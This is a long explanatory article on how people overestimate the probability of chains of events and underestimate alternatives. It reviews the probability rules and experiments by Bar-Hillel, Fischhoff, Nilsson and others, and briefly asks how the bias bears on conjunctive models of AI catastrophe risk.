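# Overestimating Chains of Events and Underestimating Alternatives: The Evidence and Its Bearing on AI Risk Estimates

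## Chains, alternatives and how their probabilities combine

Many of the events that people try to forecast depend on combinations of other events. A new product reaches the market only if the design works, the factory delivers and the regulator approves, while a reactor shuts down if any one of several parts breaks. Since at least the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people judge the probability of such events. They have found that people tend to overestimate the probability that several things will all happen and underestimate the probability that at least one of several things will happen.

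Suppose a plan has seven steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. The chance that all seven succeed is 48%. Now suppose seven things could go wrong, each with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one does is 52%. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) used this pair of cases, from a betting experiment by Bar-Hillel, to illustrate how people overestimate chains of events and underestimate alternatives.

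A compound event is defined by whether several simpler events, called its components, happen. A conjunctive event, or chain, is a compound event that happens only if every component happens. When a chain's components come in order, each one is a stage. A disjunctive event, or set of alternatives, is a compound event that happens if at least one component happens.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed both errors to anchoring, in which people start from an initial number and adjust it too little. For a compound event, that number is the probability of a single component. An estimate that stays close to it is too high for a chain and too low for a set of alternatives.

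### Multiplying and adding

The probability of a chain of two events follows from the product rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened, which is called a conditional probability. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*, give the example of a promotion and a company car. The chance of getting both is the chance of the promotion multiplied by the chance that a promoted employee gets a car, not the chance that a randomly chosen employee gets one. If the chance of promotion is 40% and a promoted employee has a 75% chance of getting a car, the chance of both is 30%.

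Longer chains work the same way, with each new factor conditional on everything before it:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

Engineers who assess the safety of spacecraft use this rule. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes an accident as a sequence in which something starts it, system A fails and system B works. The probability for system B is its chance of working given that the accident has started and A has failed. If the accident is a fire, that probability may be well below B's usual success rate.

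When the components are independent, meaning that the occurrence of some doesn't change the probability of the others, their conditional probabilities equal their individual ones, so the probability that all of them occur is the product of the individual probabilities. Seven stages at 90% each give 0.9^7, or 47.8%. Ten stages give 35%, and twenty give 12%. A person whose estimate stays near 90% is therefore further off with every stage added.

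For alternatives, the easiest way is to work out the chance that nothing happens and subtract it from one:

P(at least one) = 1 − P(none)

The probability that at least one of several independent events happens is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)…, where a, b, c… are their individual probabilities. For seven 10% chances, this gives 1 − 0.478, or 0.522. Adding the seven chances gives 70%, which is too high because the sum repeatedly counts cases in which two or more of the events happen. For two events, the exact correction is the addition rule, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The overlap hardly matters when the chances are small. Seven independent 1% chances add up to 7%, while the true figure is 6.8%. Stamatelatos and colleagues give this as one reason to analyse how a system fails rather than how it succeeds, since most failure probabilities are below 0.1 and such approximations are therefore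 accurate.

### When the components depend on each other

The combined probability of events can change a lot if they are not assumed to be independent. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, illustrate this with two events whose probabilities stay fixed at 29% and 22% while the extent to which they coincide varies.

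| How the two events are related | Both happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| The 22% event happens only when the 29% event does | 22% | 29% |
| Independent | 6.4% | 44.6% |
| They never happen together | 0% | 51% |

The top and bottom rows are the limits of what is possible for this pair. For any two events with probabilities a and b, the limits are:

- P(A and B) is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b.
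- P(A or B) is at least the larger of a and b and at most a + b (or one, if the sum is greater).

The upper limit for the chain is the probability of its less likely event, because both events can happen only when that one does. The lower limit holds because two events must overlap if their probabilities add up to more than 100%. If one event happens 70% of the time and another 90%, the total is 160%, so they must happen together at least 60% of the time. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can narrow these limits without knowing something about how the events depend on each other.

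Similar limits hold for any number of components. If we know only that each step in the seven-step plan has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed could be anything from 30% to 90%. The chance that at least one of seven 10% mishaps occurs could likewise be anything from 10% to 70%. The figures of 48% and 52% are right only if the steps are independent, or if each 90% was already conditional on every earlier step having succeeded.

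Dependence often has a known direction. Parts with the same manufacturer and the same repair history, to take an example from Ferson and colleagues, are more likely to fail together than independent parts would be. Positive dependence of this sort makes a chain more likely than simple multiplication implies, and a set of alternatives less likely. (An analyst who multiplies as though the parts were independent will therefore put the chain too low.)

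Positive dependence makes it harder to identify errors in other people's judgements, because it moves the correct answer in the same direction as anchoring moves the judged one. Someone who gives a seven-step plan a 70% chance, with each step at 90%, may have adjusted too little from 90%. Or they may believe, perhaps rightly, that a team good enough to manage the first step will probably manage the rest. We cannot tell which from the numbers alone. Drawing marbles from a bag and putting each one back avoids this problem because the draws are independent.

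### One event, two descriptions

A system has seven safeguards, all of which are needed. "All the safeguards hold" is a chain, and "at least one safeguard fails" is a set of alternatives. Exactly one of the two must be true, so their probabilities add up to 100%. If the safeguards are independent and each has a 90% chance of holding, there is a 48% chance that all of them hold and a 52% chance that at least one fails, the same figures as before.

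Overestimating the chance that all seven hold therefore means underestimating the chance that at least one fails. A manager who puts the chance that all seven hold at 75% leaves only 25% for a failure. This one mistake makes the first number 27 points too high and the second 27 points too low. Engineers routinely switch between the two descriptions. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event, such as the loss of a spacecraft, back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain how to turn it into a "success tree" for the complementary event, in which the spacecraft is not lost.

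The two probabilities must add up to 100%, but people's estimates of them may not. Someone asked the two questions a week apart may answer 75% and 40%, and the size of the error then depends on which question was asked.

Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people will be too optimistic about plans, because a plan usually succeeds only if a series of things all go right. They also concluded that people will underestimate the risk of failure in a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor or a human body, because it malfunctions if any essential part does.

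However, the direction of the error depends on whether the bad outcome requires everything to go wrong or only one thing. Suppose instead that the safeguards are backups for one another, so that any one of them is enough to prevent an accident. The accident is now the chain, because every safeguard has to fail, and safety is the set of alternatives. With three independent backups that each fail 10% of the time, the chance of an accident is 0.1%. A person who starts from 10% and adjusts down to 2% has overestimated the danger by a factor of 20.

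### What counts as a wrong answer

So far, "too high" has meant higher than the true probability, but we can't apply that standard to most forecasts. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out that people with different knowledge may properly assign different probabilities to the same event. They add that, outside random sampling, probability theory only restricts how a person's probabilities may relate to one another. Researchers have therefore used three standards, and a judgement can meet one while failing another.

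The most demanding benchmark is the true probability, which requires a setting where the experimenter knows the answer, such as drawing from a box with a known share of black marbles.

A second standard is the judge's own estimates of the components. The researcher asks for the probability of A, of B, and of both, then compares the last answer with what the other two imply. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, describe an early study by Wyer, who multiplied people's estimates for two personal attributes and found that their estimates for the pair were systematically higher than the product. This comparison does not require knowing the true probability. But if the judge thinks the two attributes tend to go together, the product is too low a benchmark, and the researcher should instead multiply the judge's probability for one attribute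 by the judge's probability for the other given the first.

The weakest standard, called the conjunction rule, is that a chain of events cannot be more probable than its least probable component. The rule holds regardless of how the events depend on one another or what their true probabilities are. Judging a chain more probable than one of its components is the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student deeply concerned with social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second option.

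The conjunction fallacy and overestimation are easy to confuse. Take two boxes, one with 50% black marbles and the other with 80%, and a single draw from each. The true chance of two black marbles is 40%. Four imaginary participants give these answers:

| Estimate for box 1 | Estimate for box 2 | Estimate for both | Against the true 40% | Against the product of own estimates | Conjunction fallacy? |
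|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 54% | Too high | Equal (54%) | No |
| 50% | 80% | 45% | Too high | Too high (40%) | No |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | Too high | Too high (40%) | Yes |
| 30% | 80% | 35% | Too low | Too high (24%) | Yes |

The participant in the second row overestimates the chain without committing the fallacy. The one in the last row commits the fallacy but underestimates the chain, because they badly misjudged the first box. The gap between the two standards becomes very large with longer chains. For the seven-step plan, any answer between 48% and 90% is an overestimate that does not violate the conjunction rule. A low rate of conjunction fallacies is therefore poor evidence that people judge chains well. The reverse inference is also unsafe. Nilsson and colleagues measured consistency with the rules separately from accuracy, and complained that research had focused so heavily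 on consistency that it had produced little evidence about how close people's estimates come to the truth.

The probability that at least one of several alternatives happens cannot be lower than the probability of the most likely one. Fisk and colleagues call breaking this rule the disjunction fallacy. But "A or B" can also mean "one or the other but not both". The rule does not apply to that reading, so an answer below the probability of A may be correct.

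Some forecasts of catastrophe from advanced AI treat it as a chain of events. Joseph Carlsmith's model of the risk from power-seeking AI, which EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses as its example of a chain, requires several conditions to hold together. Other forecasters treat survival as the chain and catastrophe as something that could happen in any of several ways. The question is whether overestimating chains and underestimating alternatives raises or lowers these estimates, and whether the answer changes when a forecaster assigns a probability to each stage and multiplies them instead of judging the overall probability intuitively.

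## The first experiments: choosing between simple and compound bets

Much of the early evidence for the two errors came from gambles in which the experimenter knew the exact chance of winning. In the best-known of these experiments, the researchers offered a simple bet and a compound bet and recorded which one people took, instead of asking them for a probability.

### Gambles with several stages

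In 1958, John Cohen, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, published experiments on compound chances with C. E. M. Hansel. The results suggested that many people add the chances at different stages when they should multiply them, according to *Evaluation of compound probabilities in sequential choice* (1971, reprinted 1982), by Cohen, Chesnick and Haran. If each of two stages has a one-in-four chance of success, multiplying gives about a 6% chance of passing both, while adding gives 50%. People can't always be adding literally, because two stages at 90% would then come to 180%. But anyone who combines chances in roughly this way will overestimate the probability of a chain of events.

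In 1969 the psychologist Paul Slovic compared two equally good gambles. One paid out if a single event of probability p occurred. The other paid out only if four events all occurred, each with probability p^(1/4), which gave the same chance of winning because (p^(1/4))⁴ = p. For instance, if the single event had a 41% chance, each of the four had an 80% chance. People were much less willing to play the single-event gamble.

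We would expect that preference from people who overestimate chains. But the two gambles were equally good, so the preference doesn't have to come from a mistaken belief. Someone might choose the longer gamble just because they find four draws slightly more entertaining than one.

Two years later Cohen and colleagues turned to situations in which a person succeeds only by choosing correctly at each of several stages, such as a journey on which the traveller has to pick a mode of transport for each leg. They thought similar problems arise in professional, administrative, political and military life. The stages are more or less independent, and the chance of a correct choice may vary from one to the next. They designed an experiment to simulate these problems, and in 1972 published a second paper confirming what they called an "inertial" effect.

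The name suggests that judged probability changes slowly as stages are added. Suppose the chance of choosing correctly is 50% at every stage. The true chance of getting through one, two, three and four stages is then 50%, 25%, 12.5% and about 6%. A hypothetical participant who shows inertia might answer 50%, 40%, 33% and 28%. These answers fall, but the fourth is more than four times the true chance. Tversky and Kahneman later cited the 1972 paper to support their general claim that people overestimate the probability of chains of events.

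People can also overestimate their success in a task of this kind by overrating their chance at each stage. Cohen and colleagues noted that people who have to find a hidden target don't seem to guess at random, but try to work out where the experimenter has put it. If there are four hiding places at each of three stages, a random guesser has a 1.6% chance of finding all three targets. A person who wrongly believes they can guess right 40% of the time would put the chance at 6.4%, which is about four times too high even though they multiplied correctly. Drawing marbles blindly from a bag leaves less room for this mistake, since the experimenter can state the chance at each draw and the player has no decision to make.

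### Bar-Hillel's three bets

Maya Bar-Hillel tested chains and alternatives together in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). Participants chose between a simple bet, on a single elementary event, and a compound bet, on an event made up of a series of such events. Tversky and Kahneman described three of the bets, which all involve drawing marbles from a bag of red and white ones. In the two compound bets, the player puts each marble back before drawing the next.

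| Bet | Share of red marbles | The player wins by drawing | True chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 90% | red seven times in a row | 47.8% |
| Simple | 50% | red once | 50% |
| Alternatives | 10% | red at least once in seven tries | 52.2% |

In the experiment, most people chose the bet on the chain over the simple bet, even though the chain was less likely to win. Most also chose the simple bet over the bet on alternatives, and again the bet they chose was less likely to win. Tversky and Kahneman write that "a significant majority" preferred the chain to the simple bet, but they give no percentages for either choice.

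Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates of a compound event's probability are biased towards the probability of its components, which here is 90% for each event in the chain and 10% for each alternative.

A participant could also make both wrong choices while holding consistent beliefs. Losing the bet on alternatives means drawing seven whites in a row from a bag that is 90% white, which is exactly as likely as winning the chain, so a participant who overestimates one probability should also overestimate the other.

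Unlike Slovic's participants, Bar-Hillel's had something to lose by following their preference, though not much. The wrong choice reduces the chance of winning by 2.2 percentage points, which costs 22 cents on average if the prize is $10. Most people erred in the direction Bar-Hillel had predicted. Carelessness over such small stakes wouldn't by itself explain this, because it would have split the choices about evenly.

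### What a choice between bets reveals

If two bets pay the same prize, they differ only in the chance of winning it. Suppose that winning is worth u(win) to a person and losing is worth u(lose). Standard decision theory gives each bet the value

P(win) × u(win) + (1 − P(win)) × u(lose)

As long as the person would rather win than lose, the bet with the higher P(win) has the higher value, no matter how much they care about money or how cautious they are. Their choice between two such bets can therefore show which event they think is more likely, without their having to name a number.

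Some decision theorists, including L. J. Savage and Bruno de Finetti, go further and define a person's probabilities by the bets that person is willing to accept, provided that the choices satisfy certain axioms. Tversky and Kahneman objected that people usually judge how likely an event is first and then choose a bet based on that judgment. On either view, someone who prefers the seven-draw chain to the simple bet has assigned the chain a probability above 50%.

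This choice doesn't show how much a participant overestimates the chain. A participant who starts at 90% has to come down 42 points to reach the correct answer of 48%. One who comes down 39 points ends at 51%, a trivial error, while one who comes down only 5 points ends at 85%, a very large error. Both pick the chain, so an experimenter who sees only this choice can't tell them apart. To measure the error, the experimenter would have to keep adding red marbles to the simple bag until the participant switched. A person who switches when the bag is 70% red is treating the chain as a 70% chance.

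Researchers at the time had reasons to distrust the numbers people gave when asked how likely an event was, although asking was quicker than having them choose between bets. Seghers, Fryback and Goodman (1973), in *Relative Variance Preferences in a Choice-Among-Bets Paradigm*, pointed out that people tend to state different likelihoods for the same event depending on how they have to respond.

Preferences between bets have a similar weakness. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic compared bets that offered a good chance of a modest prize with long shots at a bigger one. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained that people set a price by starting from the amount to be won and adjusting downwards, but have no natural starting point when they choose between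 bets. This reversal is less of a concern when both bets carry the same prize. But it means that people don't always consult a settled valuation when they choose, and inferring a belief from a choice assumes that they do something close to that.

### Could people simply like the chain better?

Bar-Hillel's participants may have known the odds well enough and preferred the chain for some other reason. They may have enjoyed drawing several times, or liked having a good chance at every draw. These explanations predict different choices.

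| What guides the choice | Chain or simple? | Simple or alternatives? |
|---|---|---|
| The true chance of winning | Simple | Alternatives |
| A liking for repeated draws | Chain | Alternatives |
| A dislike of repeated draws | Simple | Simple |
| An estimate too close to the chance at one draw | Chain | Simple |
| A liking for good odds at each draw | Chain | Simple |
| What most people chose | Chain | Simple |

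A liking for repeated draws would explain Slovic's result, but not both of Bar-Hillel's. Someone who enjoys drawing seven times should have chosen the bet on alternatives over the simple bet, and most people didn't. A general dislike of complicated bets can't explain the other pair, where people preferred the chain to the simple bet.

A preference for good odds on each draw is harder to dismiss because it leads to exactly the choices that Bar-Hillel observed. Participants might simply prefer the bag with 90% red marbles to the one with 50%, and the one with 50% to the one with 10%. Someone who chooses this way never estimates the chance of drawing seven reds in a row, so their choice doesn't show what they would say if asked, and they might answer correctly.

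Budescu and Fischer (2001), in *The same but different*, similarly distinguished misunderstanding a chance process from having an attitude towards it. Under classical theory, people should value a gamble by its outcomes and their overall probabilities, however many stages it has. Earlier studies had found that most people break this rule by preferring a gamble on several likely events to an equivalent gamble on a single event. People also tended to prefer gambles whose earlier stages had the higher probabilities.

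Budescu and Fischer asked 40 people to choose between the gambles in each of 30 pairs and to explain their choices. The two gambles in a pair had the same outcomes and the same overall probabilities, but could differ in features such as the number and order of their stages. Half the participants saw gambles for gains and half saw gambles for losses. People who stood to gain preferred to have the highest probability at the first stage and the lowest at the last, while those who stood to lose preferred the opposite order.

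The order of the stages does not change the true chance, since 90% followed by 50% and 50% followed by 90% both come to 45%. People could still show this pattern if they give too much weight to the first stage, because a gamble that starts with a 90% chance will then seem more likely to reach its outcome, which is attractive if the outcome is a prize and unattractive if it is a loss. Feelings could also produce the pattern. A player with a 90% chance at the first stage will probably still have a chance at the prize after it, and a player facing a loss may want the danger to pass early. The reasons people gave most often were hope, fun, simplicity, stress and time, which suggests that at least some of them were responding to the experience of playing.

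In *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido found that people value compound risks differently from simple risks with the same overall chance of winning, and become more averse to compound risks as that chance rises. This makes it even less plausible that a general taste for compound gambles explains Bar-Hillel's result, though it doesn't rule out a taste for likely draws.

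The way participants are paid also matters. Many experimenters collect a long series of choices from each person and then pay out on one picked at random. With 30 choices, a bet with a 50% chance of winning has only a 1.7% chance of producing any money, so even the simple bets become compound ones. In *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) compared this procedure with one in which each person made a single choice. In the single-choice version, they found no violations of the rule that a compound gamble should be treated like its simple equivalent. This is a reason for caution about any small preference recorded over a long series of bets, but it doesn't show that people can work out the chance of seven successive draws.

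Some mistaken beliefs about chance should make people less willing to bet on a chain. Tversky and Kahneman describe the gambler's fallacy, in which people who have watched a long run of red on a roulette wheel think that black is due. Someone who believes this and has drawn six red marbles will expect a white one next, and so should be wary of betting on seven reds. After six whites, the same person will think that a red is due, which makes a bet on at least one red look better than it is. Both effects push people towards the correct choices in Bar-Hillel's pairs. The fallacy can also affect choices made for real money. In *Negative recency, randomization device choice, and reduction of compound lotteries*, Kaivanto and Kroll (2012) offered people equivalent lotteries run with different randomising devices. People preferred some of these lotteries to others, and their choices were consistent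 with a distorted sense of conditional probability, even after controlling for limits on their ability to calculate. If Bar-Hillel's participants had any such tendency, something else must have outweighed it.

Later experiments that collected numerical estimates provide the best evidence that mistaken estimates at least partly explain these choices. Nilsson and colleagues, for example, found that even people rewarded for accuracy gave estimates for a pair of draws that were about 17 points too high on average.

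### From marbles to plans and reactors

Tversky and Kahneman took up Bar-Hillel's experiment almost immediately, describing it in a July 1973 Oregon Research Institute research bulletin, written for a conference in Rome, and again in their 1974 article in *Science*. In nearly identical passages, they present the marble bets as an illustration of a general finding, explain the finding by anchoring, and then apply it to plans and complex systems.

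Tversky and Kahneman cited Bar-Hillel's experiment and the 1972 paper by Cohen and colleagues as evidence that people overestimate chains, but only Bar-Hillel's experiment as evidence that people underestimate alternatives. They said that anchoring readily explains both errors, and they had separate experiments showing that people anchor on other kinds of numbers. However, the marble bets did not test anchoring against other explanations.

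Tversky and Kahneman cited no data when they extended the finding to plans and systems. They reasoned from the structure of the event, and their arithmetic is sound. If a machine has 1,000 essential parts and each has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail. But they inferred, and did not observe, that people who judge real plans and machines make the same mistake as people who bet on marbles.

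These results might not carry over to real projects. In the marble bets, the experimenter states the chance of drawing a red marble, which gives people an obvious number to start from. A project manager isn't given the chance of success for each stage. When asked whether a product will launch on time, the manager may never think about the stages separately. They may start from how the last few launches went, which already reflects what can go wrong along the way.

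Plans can be too optimistic even when planners combine the stages correctly. Suppose a manager thinks that each of seven independent stages has a 95% chance of success when the true figure is 85%. Multiplying correctly, the manager gives the plan a 70% chance, but its real chance is 32%. The error comes entirely from the estimates for the individual stages. Evidence that projects run late therefore can't confirm the extension to planning unless somebody also records how likely the planners thought each stage was to succeed.

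Tversky and Kahneman's work on availability, the habit of judging an event by how easily examples come to mind, suggests that people can either overestimate or underestimate a risk that has several possible causes. They observed that people evaluate the danger of an expedition by imagining difficulties it is not equipped to handle, any one of which could ruin it. If someone vividly portrays many such difficulties, the expedition can seem exceedingly dangerous, however unlikely they are. If some of the dangers are hard to imagine, people may grossly underestimate the risk. Tversky and Kahneman wrote only that the structure of an event "sometimes" allows us to infer the direction of the anchoring bias.

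## How far off are people's numbers for a chain of events?

Bar-Hillel's bets showed the direction of the error but not its size. Measuring the size requires asking people for a number and comparing it with the right answer. According to *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, psychological studies of joint probabilities mostly ask people instead to compare the probability of A with that of "A and B". In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked 210 people for the number in several different ways.

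### Three spinners that all have to land on black

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist in Oregon, was interested in unlikely but serious sequences of events, such as a faulty valve in a nuclear plant going unnoticed until an emergency, when the backup valve happens to be out of service. The experiment used simpler events. People looked at three spinners, each a circle with a black sector, and estimated the probability that all three arrows would stop in the black.

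Each person judged twelve sets of spinners. The true probability was 0.2% for four of the sets, 1.6% for another four and 12.5% for the last four. Sets with the same probability could look different. One of the 12.5% sets had three spinners that were each half black, while another had spinners that were 25%, 60% and 84% black.

Fischhoff also varied the presentation. Of the 210 participants, 62 saw plain spinners and 53 imagined a lottery that paid $100 if all three arrows stopped in the black. Another 59 imagined the same lottery with the spinners turning one at a time and the game ending at the first failure. The remaining 36 were given three events with stated chances, such as 60%, 35% and 71%, instead of spinners. The presentation had no consistent effect on people's estimates, so the table combines the four groups.

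| True chance that all three land on black | Mean answer, everyone | Mean answer, people who mostly obeyed the conjunction rule | Mean answer, people who mostly broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 19.4% |
| 1.6% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 30.3% |
| 12.5% | 32.2% | 14.9% | 52.8% |

The mean answer was about 2.6 times too high for the most likely sets, eight times too high for the middle ones and nearly 40 times too high for the least likely. People gave higher numbers to the likelier sets, but their answers varied far too little. The 12.5% sets were about 60 times as likely to succeed as the 0.2% sets, but the mean answer for them was only four times as high.

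The 40-fold figure probably overstates the typical person's error. Nobody can answer below zero, so when an event is rare, a few very high answers can raise the mean and low answers can't offset them. If nine people correctly answered 0.2% and a tenth answered 50%, the mean would be about 5.2%.

To allow for slips in judging the size of a sector, Fischhoff counted a violation of the conjunction rule only if the answer for all three spinners was more than two percentage points above the chance for the least likely one. Even with this allowance, only 47 people (22%) never broke the rule. The "mostly obeyed" column covers the 45% who broke it at most twice in twelve attempts, and the "mostly broke" column covers the 27% who broke it at least ten times.

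People in the "mostly obeyed" column were nearly right about the 12.5% sets, though still more than seven times too high for the rarest ones. But Fischhoff sorted people by their answers, and anyone who gives high answers will tend to break the rule. Part of the gap between the columns therefore comes from the sorting, so the "mostly obeyed" column isn't a reliable measure of how well people who understand chains perform.

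The people who mostly obeyed the rule made a different mistake. Their mean answer was 20% for three half-black spinners but 11% for the set with 25%, 60% and 84%, although the true chance was 12.5% for both. Fischhoff reports that Lita Furby, who helped with the project, suggested that these people started from the chance for the least likely spinner and adjusted downwards too little. Someone who does this will give a lower answer when the least likely spinner has a smaller black sector, even if larger black sectors on the other two keep the true chance the same.

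### Where the error comes from

People got the chain wrong mainly because they combined the chances badly. Fischhoff also showed most of them twelve single spinners, and they judged these accurately. On average, they put a half-black spinner at 49% or 50% and one that was 12.5% black at about 12%. For a single spinner that was only 0.2% black, the average estimate was between 0.7% and 1.0%, depending on the group, compared with 7.7% when the same chance depended on three spinners. People who broke the conjunction rule judged single spinners much as other people did.

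Another possibility is that people had a good feel for the chance but couldn't express it as a number. To test this, Fischhoff asked a separate group to colour black sectors on blank spinners to produce a given chance of three blacks. For a 25% chance, each spinner needs to be about 63% black. The average sector people drew covered only 38% of the spinner, which gives about a 6% chance of three blacks. They treated a 6% chance as 25%, so people overestimated the chance even when they drew sectors instead of giving numbers.

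Fischhoff's figures are also close to earlier ones. The mean answer was 34% for three half-black spinners and 13% for three quarter-black ones; the true chances are 12.5% and 1.6%. Fischhoff notes that Cohen and colleagues found 30% and 11% for the same odds in 1971, and that Bar-Hillel found 15% for three events with a 25% chance each.

Spinners are abstract, so Fischhoff tried two versions that were more realistic. In one, the three spinners stood for the chances that a landfill would leak toxic chemicals, that a person would be exposed to them and that the exposure would make the person ill. The mean answers were 7.7%, 14.1% and 29.7%, almost the same as before. Whether people imagined themselves or somebody else living near the site made no difference, which counts against wishful thinking as an explanation.

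In the other version, 43 people made up their own events to fit a stated chance, such as an international event with a 75% chance or a personal event with a 10% chance. They then judged how likely it was that three of these unrelated events would all happen. The mean answer was 18% for a trio with a true chance of 1.3%, and 32% for one with a true chance of 13%.

The landfill version came from a survey sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which used a pair of spinners, one for exposure and one for death if exposed, to explain the risk from hazardous waste. Fischhoff concluded that this is a poor way to communicate a small risk, because many people who see the two larger chances will greatly overestimate the combined one.

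### At least one success in twelve

After judging the twelve sets of spinners, people estimated the probability that at least one set would come up all black. The correct probability is 45.5%, and their estimates look quite accurate at first sight.

| Presentation | Mean answer, everyone | Mean calculated from people's own estimates for the twelve sets | Mean answer, people who mostly obeyed the conjunction rule |
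|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spinners | 54% | 74% | 46% |
| Lottery | 35% | 72% | 23% |
| Lottery, one spinner at a time | 44% | 79% | 28% |
| Stated chances | 52% | 84% | 38% |

The answers were close to the truth because two errors nearly cancelled. People overestimated each set's chance of success. Combining those estimates correctly would have put the chance of at least one success at 72% to 84%, which is far too high. But people also underestimated how quickly separate chances add up, and this brought their answers down to between 35% and 54%.

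If twelve independent events each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 46%. A person who thinks each event has an 11% chance should put the chance of at least one at 75%. If they say 46% instead, they have overestimated each event and underestimated the combined chance, and these two large errors cancel out.

The last column of the table suggests what happens when one of the errors shrinks. The people who mostly obeyed the conjunction rule estimated the individual sets more accurately, so less inflation was left to offset the second error. Their mean answer was almost exactly right in the plain-spinner group, but between 8 and 23 points too low in the other three. In two of the four groups, their better judgement of the chains made them less accurate on this question than the group as a whole, and in a third they were about equally inaccurate.

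People also said how many of the twelve sets they expected to succeed. The correct number is 0.57, but the mean answer in all four groups was more than three. This is hard to reconcile with their other answer, because anyone who expects three of twelve independent attempts to succeed should be at least 97% sure that one will.

Fischhoff repeated the "at least one" question with the twelve single spinners. People had judged these well, so there was little inflation to hide the second error. Their own estimates implied a 99.6% chance that at least one arrow would stop in the black, but their mean answer was 67%. That is lower than the chance of success on just one of the twelve spinners, the one that was 84% black.

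### Experience and memory

Fischhoff's participants could see the odds but had no practice with them. Nilsson and colleagues tested whether experience helps, using students in Basel, most of whom had taken a statistics course. In their first experiment, 29 students watched a computer draw 40 marbles from each of five boxes. The students then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, or a particular pair from two boxes. Most then repeated the procedure. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a bonus.

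Their estimates for single marbles were only 3 or 4 percentage points too high on average. Their estimates for pairs were 18 points too high in the first round and 17 in the second, so the extra experience barely reduced the overestimation.

It did help the students rank the pairs more accurately. The correlation between their estimates and the true chances rose from 0.41 to 0.62, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly in step. But a student can rank pairs perfectly and still make large errors. If three pairs have true chances of 10%, 20% and 40%, answers of 30%, 40% and 60% put them in the right order but are each 20 points too high. Someone who makes this kind of error could reliably pick the most promising of several plans while being much too confident that it will work.

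The second experiment tested whether people overestimate chains partly because they have too much to keep in mind. 41 students saw 100 draws from each of four boxes in each of three rounds, and estimated the chance of a coloured marble for each box. The computer then displayed these estimates on the boxes for about half the students while they judged the pairs. The other students had to remember their estimates.

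The students who relied on memory overestimated the pairs by 20 points on average, while those who could see their own estimates overestimated by 8. The second group also ranked the pairs better, with an average correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.38. They still had to combine the two numbers in their heads, and nobody told them to multiply.

A simpler change, having people rate each part before the combination, seems to help for the same reason. Stolarz-Fantino, Fantino and colleagues (2003), in *The Conjunction Effect*, asked 211 students to rate how likely it was that a dull, compulsive man called Ralph had various jobs and hobbies. When students rated a combination of job and hobby first, 57% committed the conjunction fallacy. When they rated it last, with their earlier ratings in front of them, 31% did.

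### What happens when the chain gets longer

Most of these experiments used chains of only two or three events. As chains got longer, people's answers would have to fall quickly to match the true chance.

Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues told 450 students that a man called Bill had an 80% chance of being an accountant and a 20% chance of playing jazz as a hobby. On average, the students put the chance of both at 36%. With an added 10% chance that Bill surfs, the same students put the chance of all three at 24%. If the facts about Bill are independent, the right answers are 16% and 1.6%, so adding surfing should have lowered the students' answer by 90% rather than by a third.

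Even if the facts tend to go together, the chance of the pair can't exceed 20% and the chance of all three can't exceed 10%.

Irvine (2024), in *Paradoxes and Probabilities*, found that mock jurors responded even less to the length of the chain. In a US civil case, the person suing usually has to prove several separate points, called elements. Irvine gave 766 people a dispute over faulty plumbing in a house sale and asked some to consider two elements and others four. On average, they put the probability that the buyer had proved the whole case at 66% with two elements and 68% with four.

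The participants did pay attention to the details, since they gave a mean of 82% when Irvine made the buyer's evidence strong and 53% when it was weak. The extra elements were probably not so closely tied to the first two that they added no uncertainty. Irvine used people's own estimates to calculate how much the number of elements should have mattered if they were multiplying, and the data ruled out even the smallest difference this implied.

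Still, jurors are an imperfect test of how people judge chains, because instructions in some US states can be read as requiring a verdict for the plaintiff whenever each element is more likely than not. A participant who thinks two elements at 60% each are enough to win may be interpreting the law that way, rather than mistakenly believing that the chance of both is 60%.

### How much people differ

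People vary widely around the averages. In the last round of the second Basel experiment, 20 students judged pairs with their own estimates in view. Eight of them broke the conjunction rule in fewer than 10% of their judgements, and six broke it in more than 90%.

The six students who nearly always broke the conjunction rule gave the most consistent estimates from one round to the next, with an average correlation of 0.92, so they weren't answering carelessly. Nilsson and colleagues concluded that such students were taking something close to a weighted average of the two chances, while others were multiplying them. Seeing their estimates displayed helped the multipliers multiply more accurately, but it also helped the averagers average more reliably, and the averagers broke the rule more often with the display than without it.

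The improvement from 20 points to 8 was uneven. Some students became nearly right, while others kept making the same mistake more precisely.

Irvine found fewer people who multiplied the probabilities in a later study. In it, 251 people each judged twelve versions of a court case with two independent elements and a stated probability for each element. Irvine then looked for the rule that best fitted each person's twelve answers.

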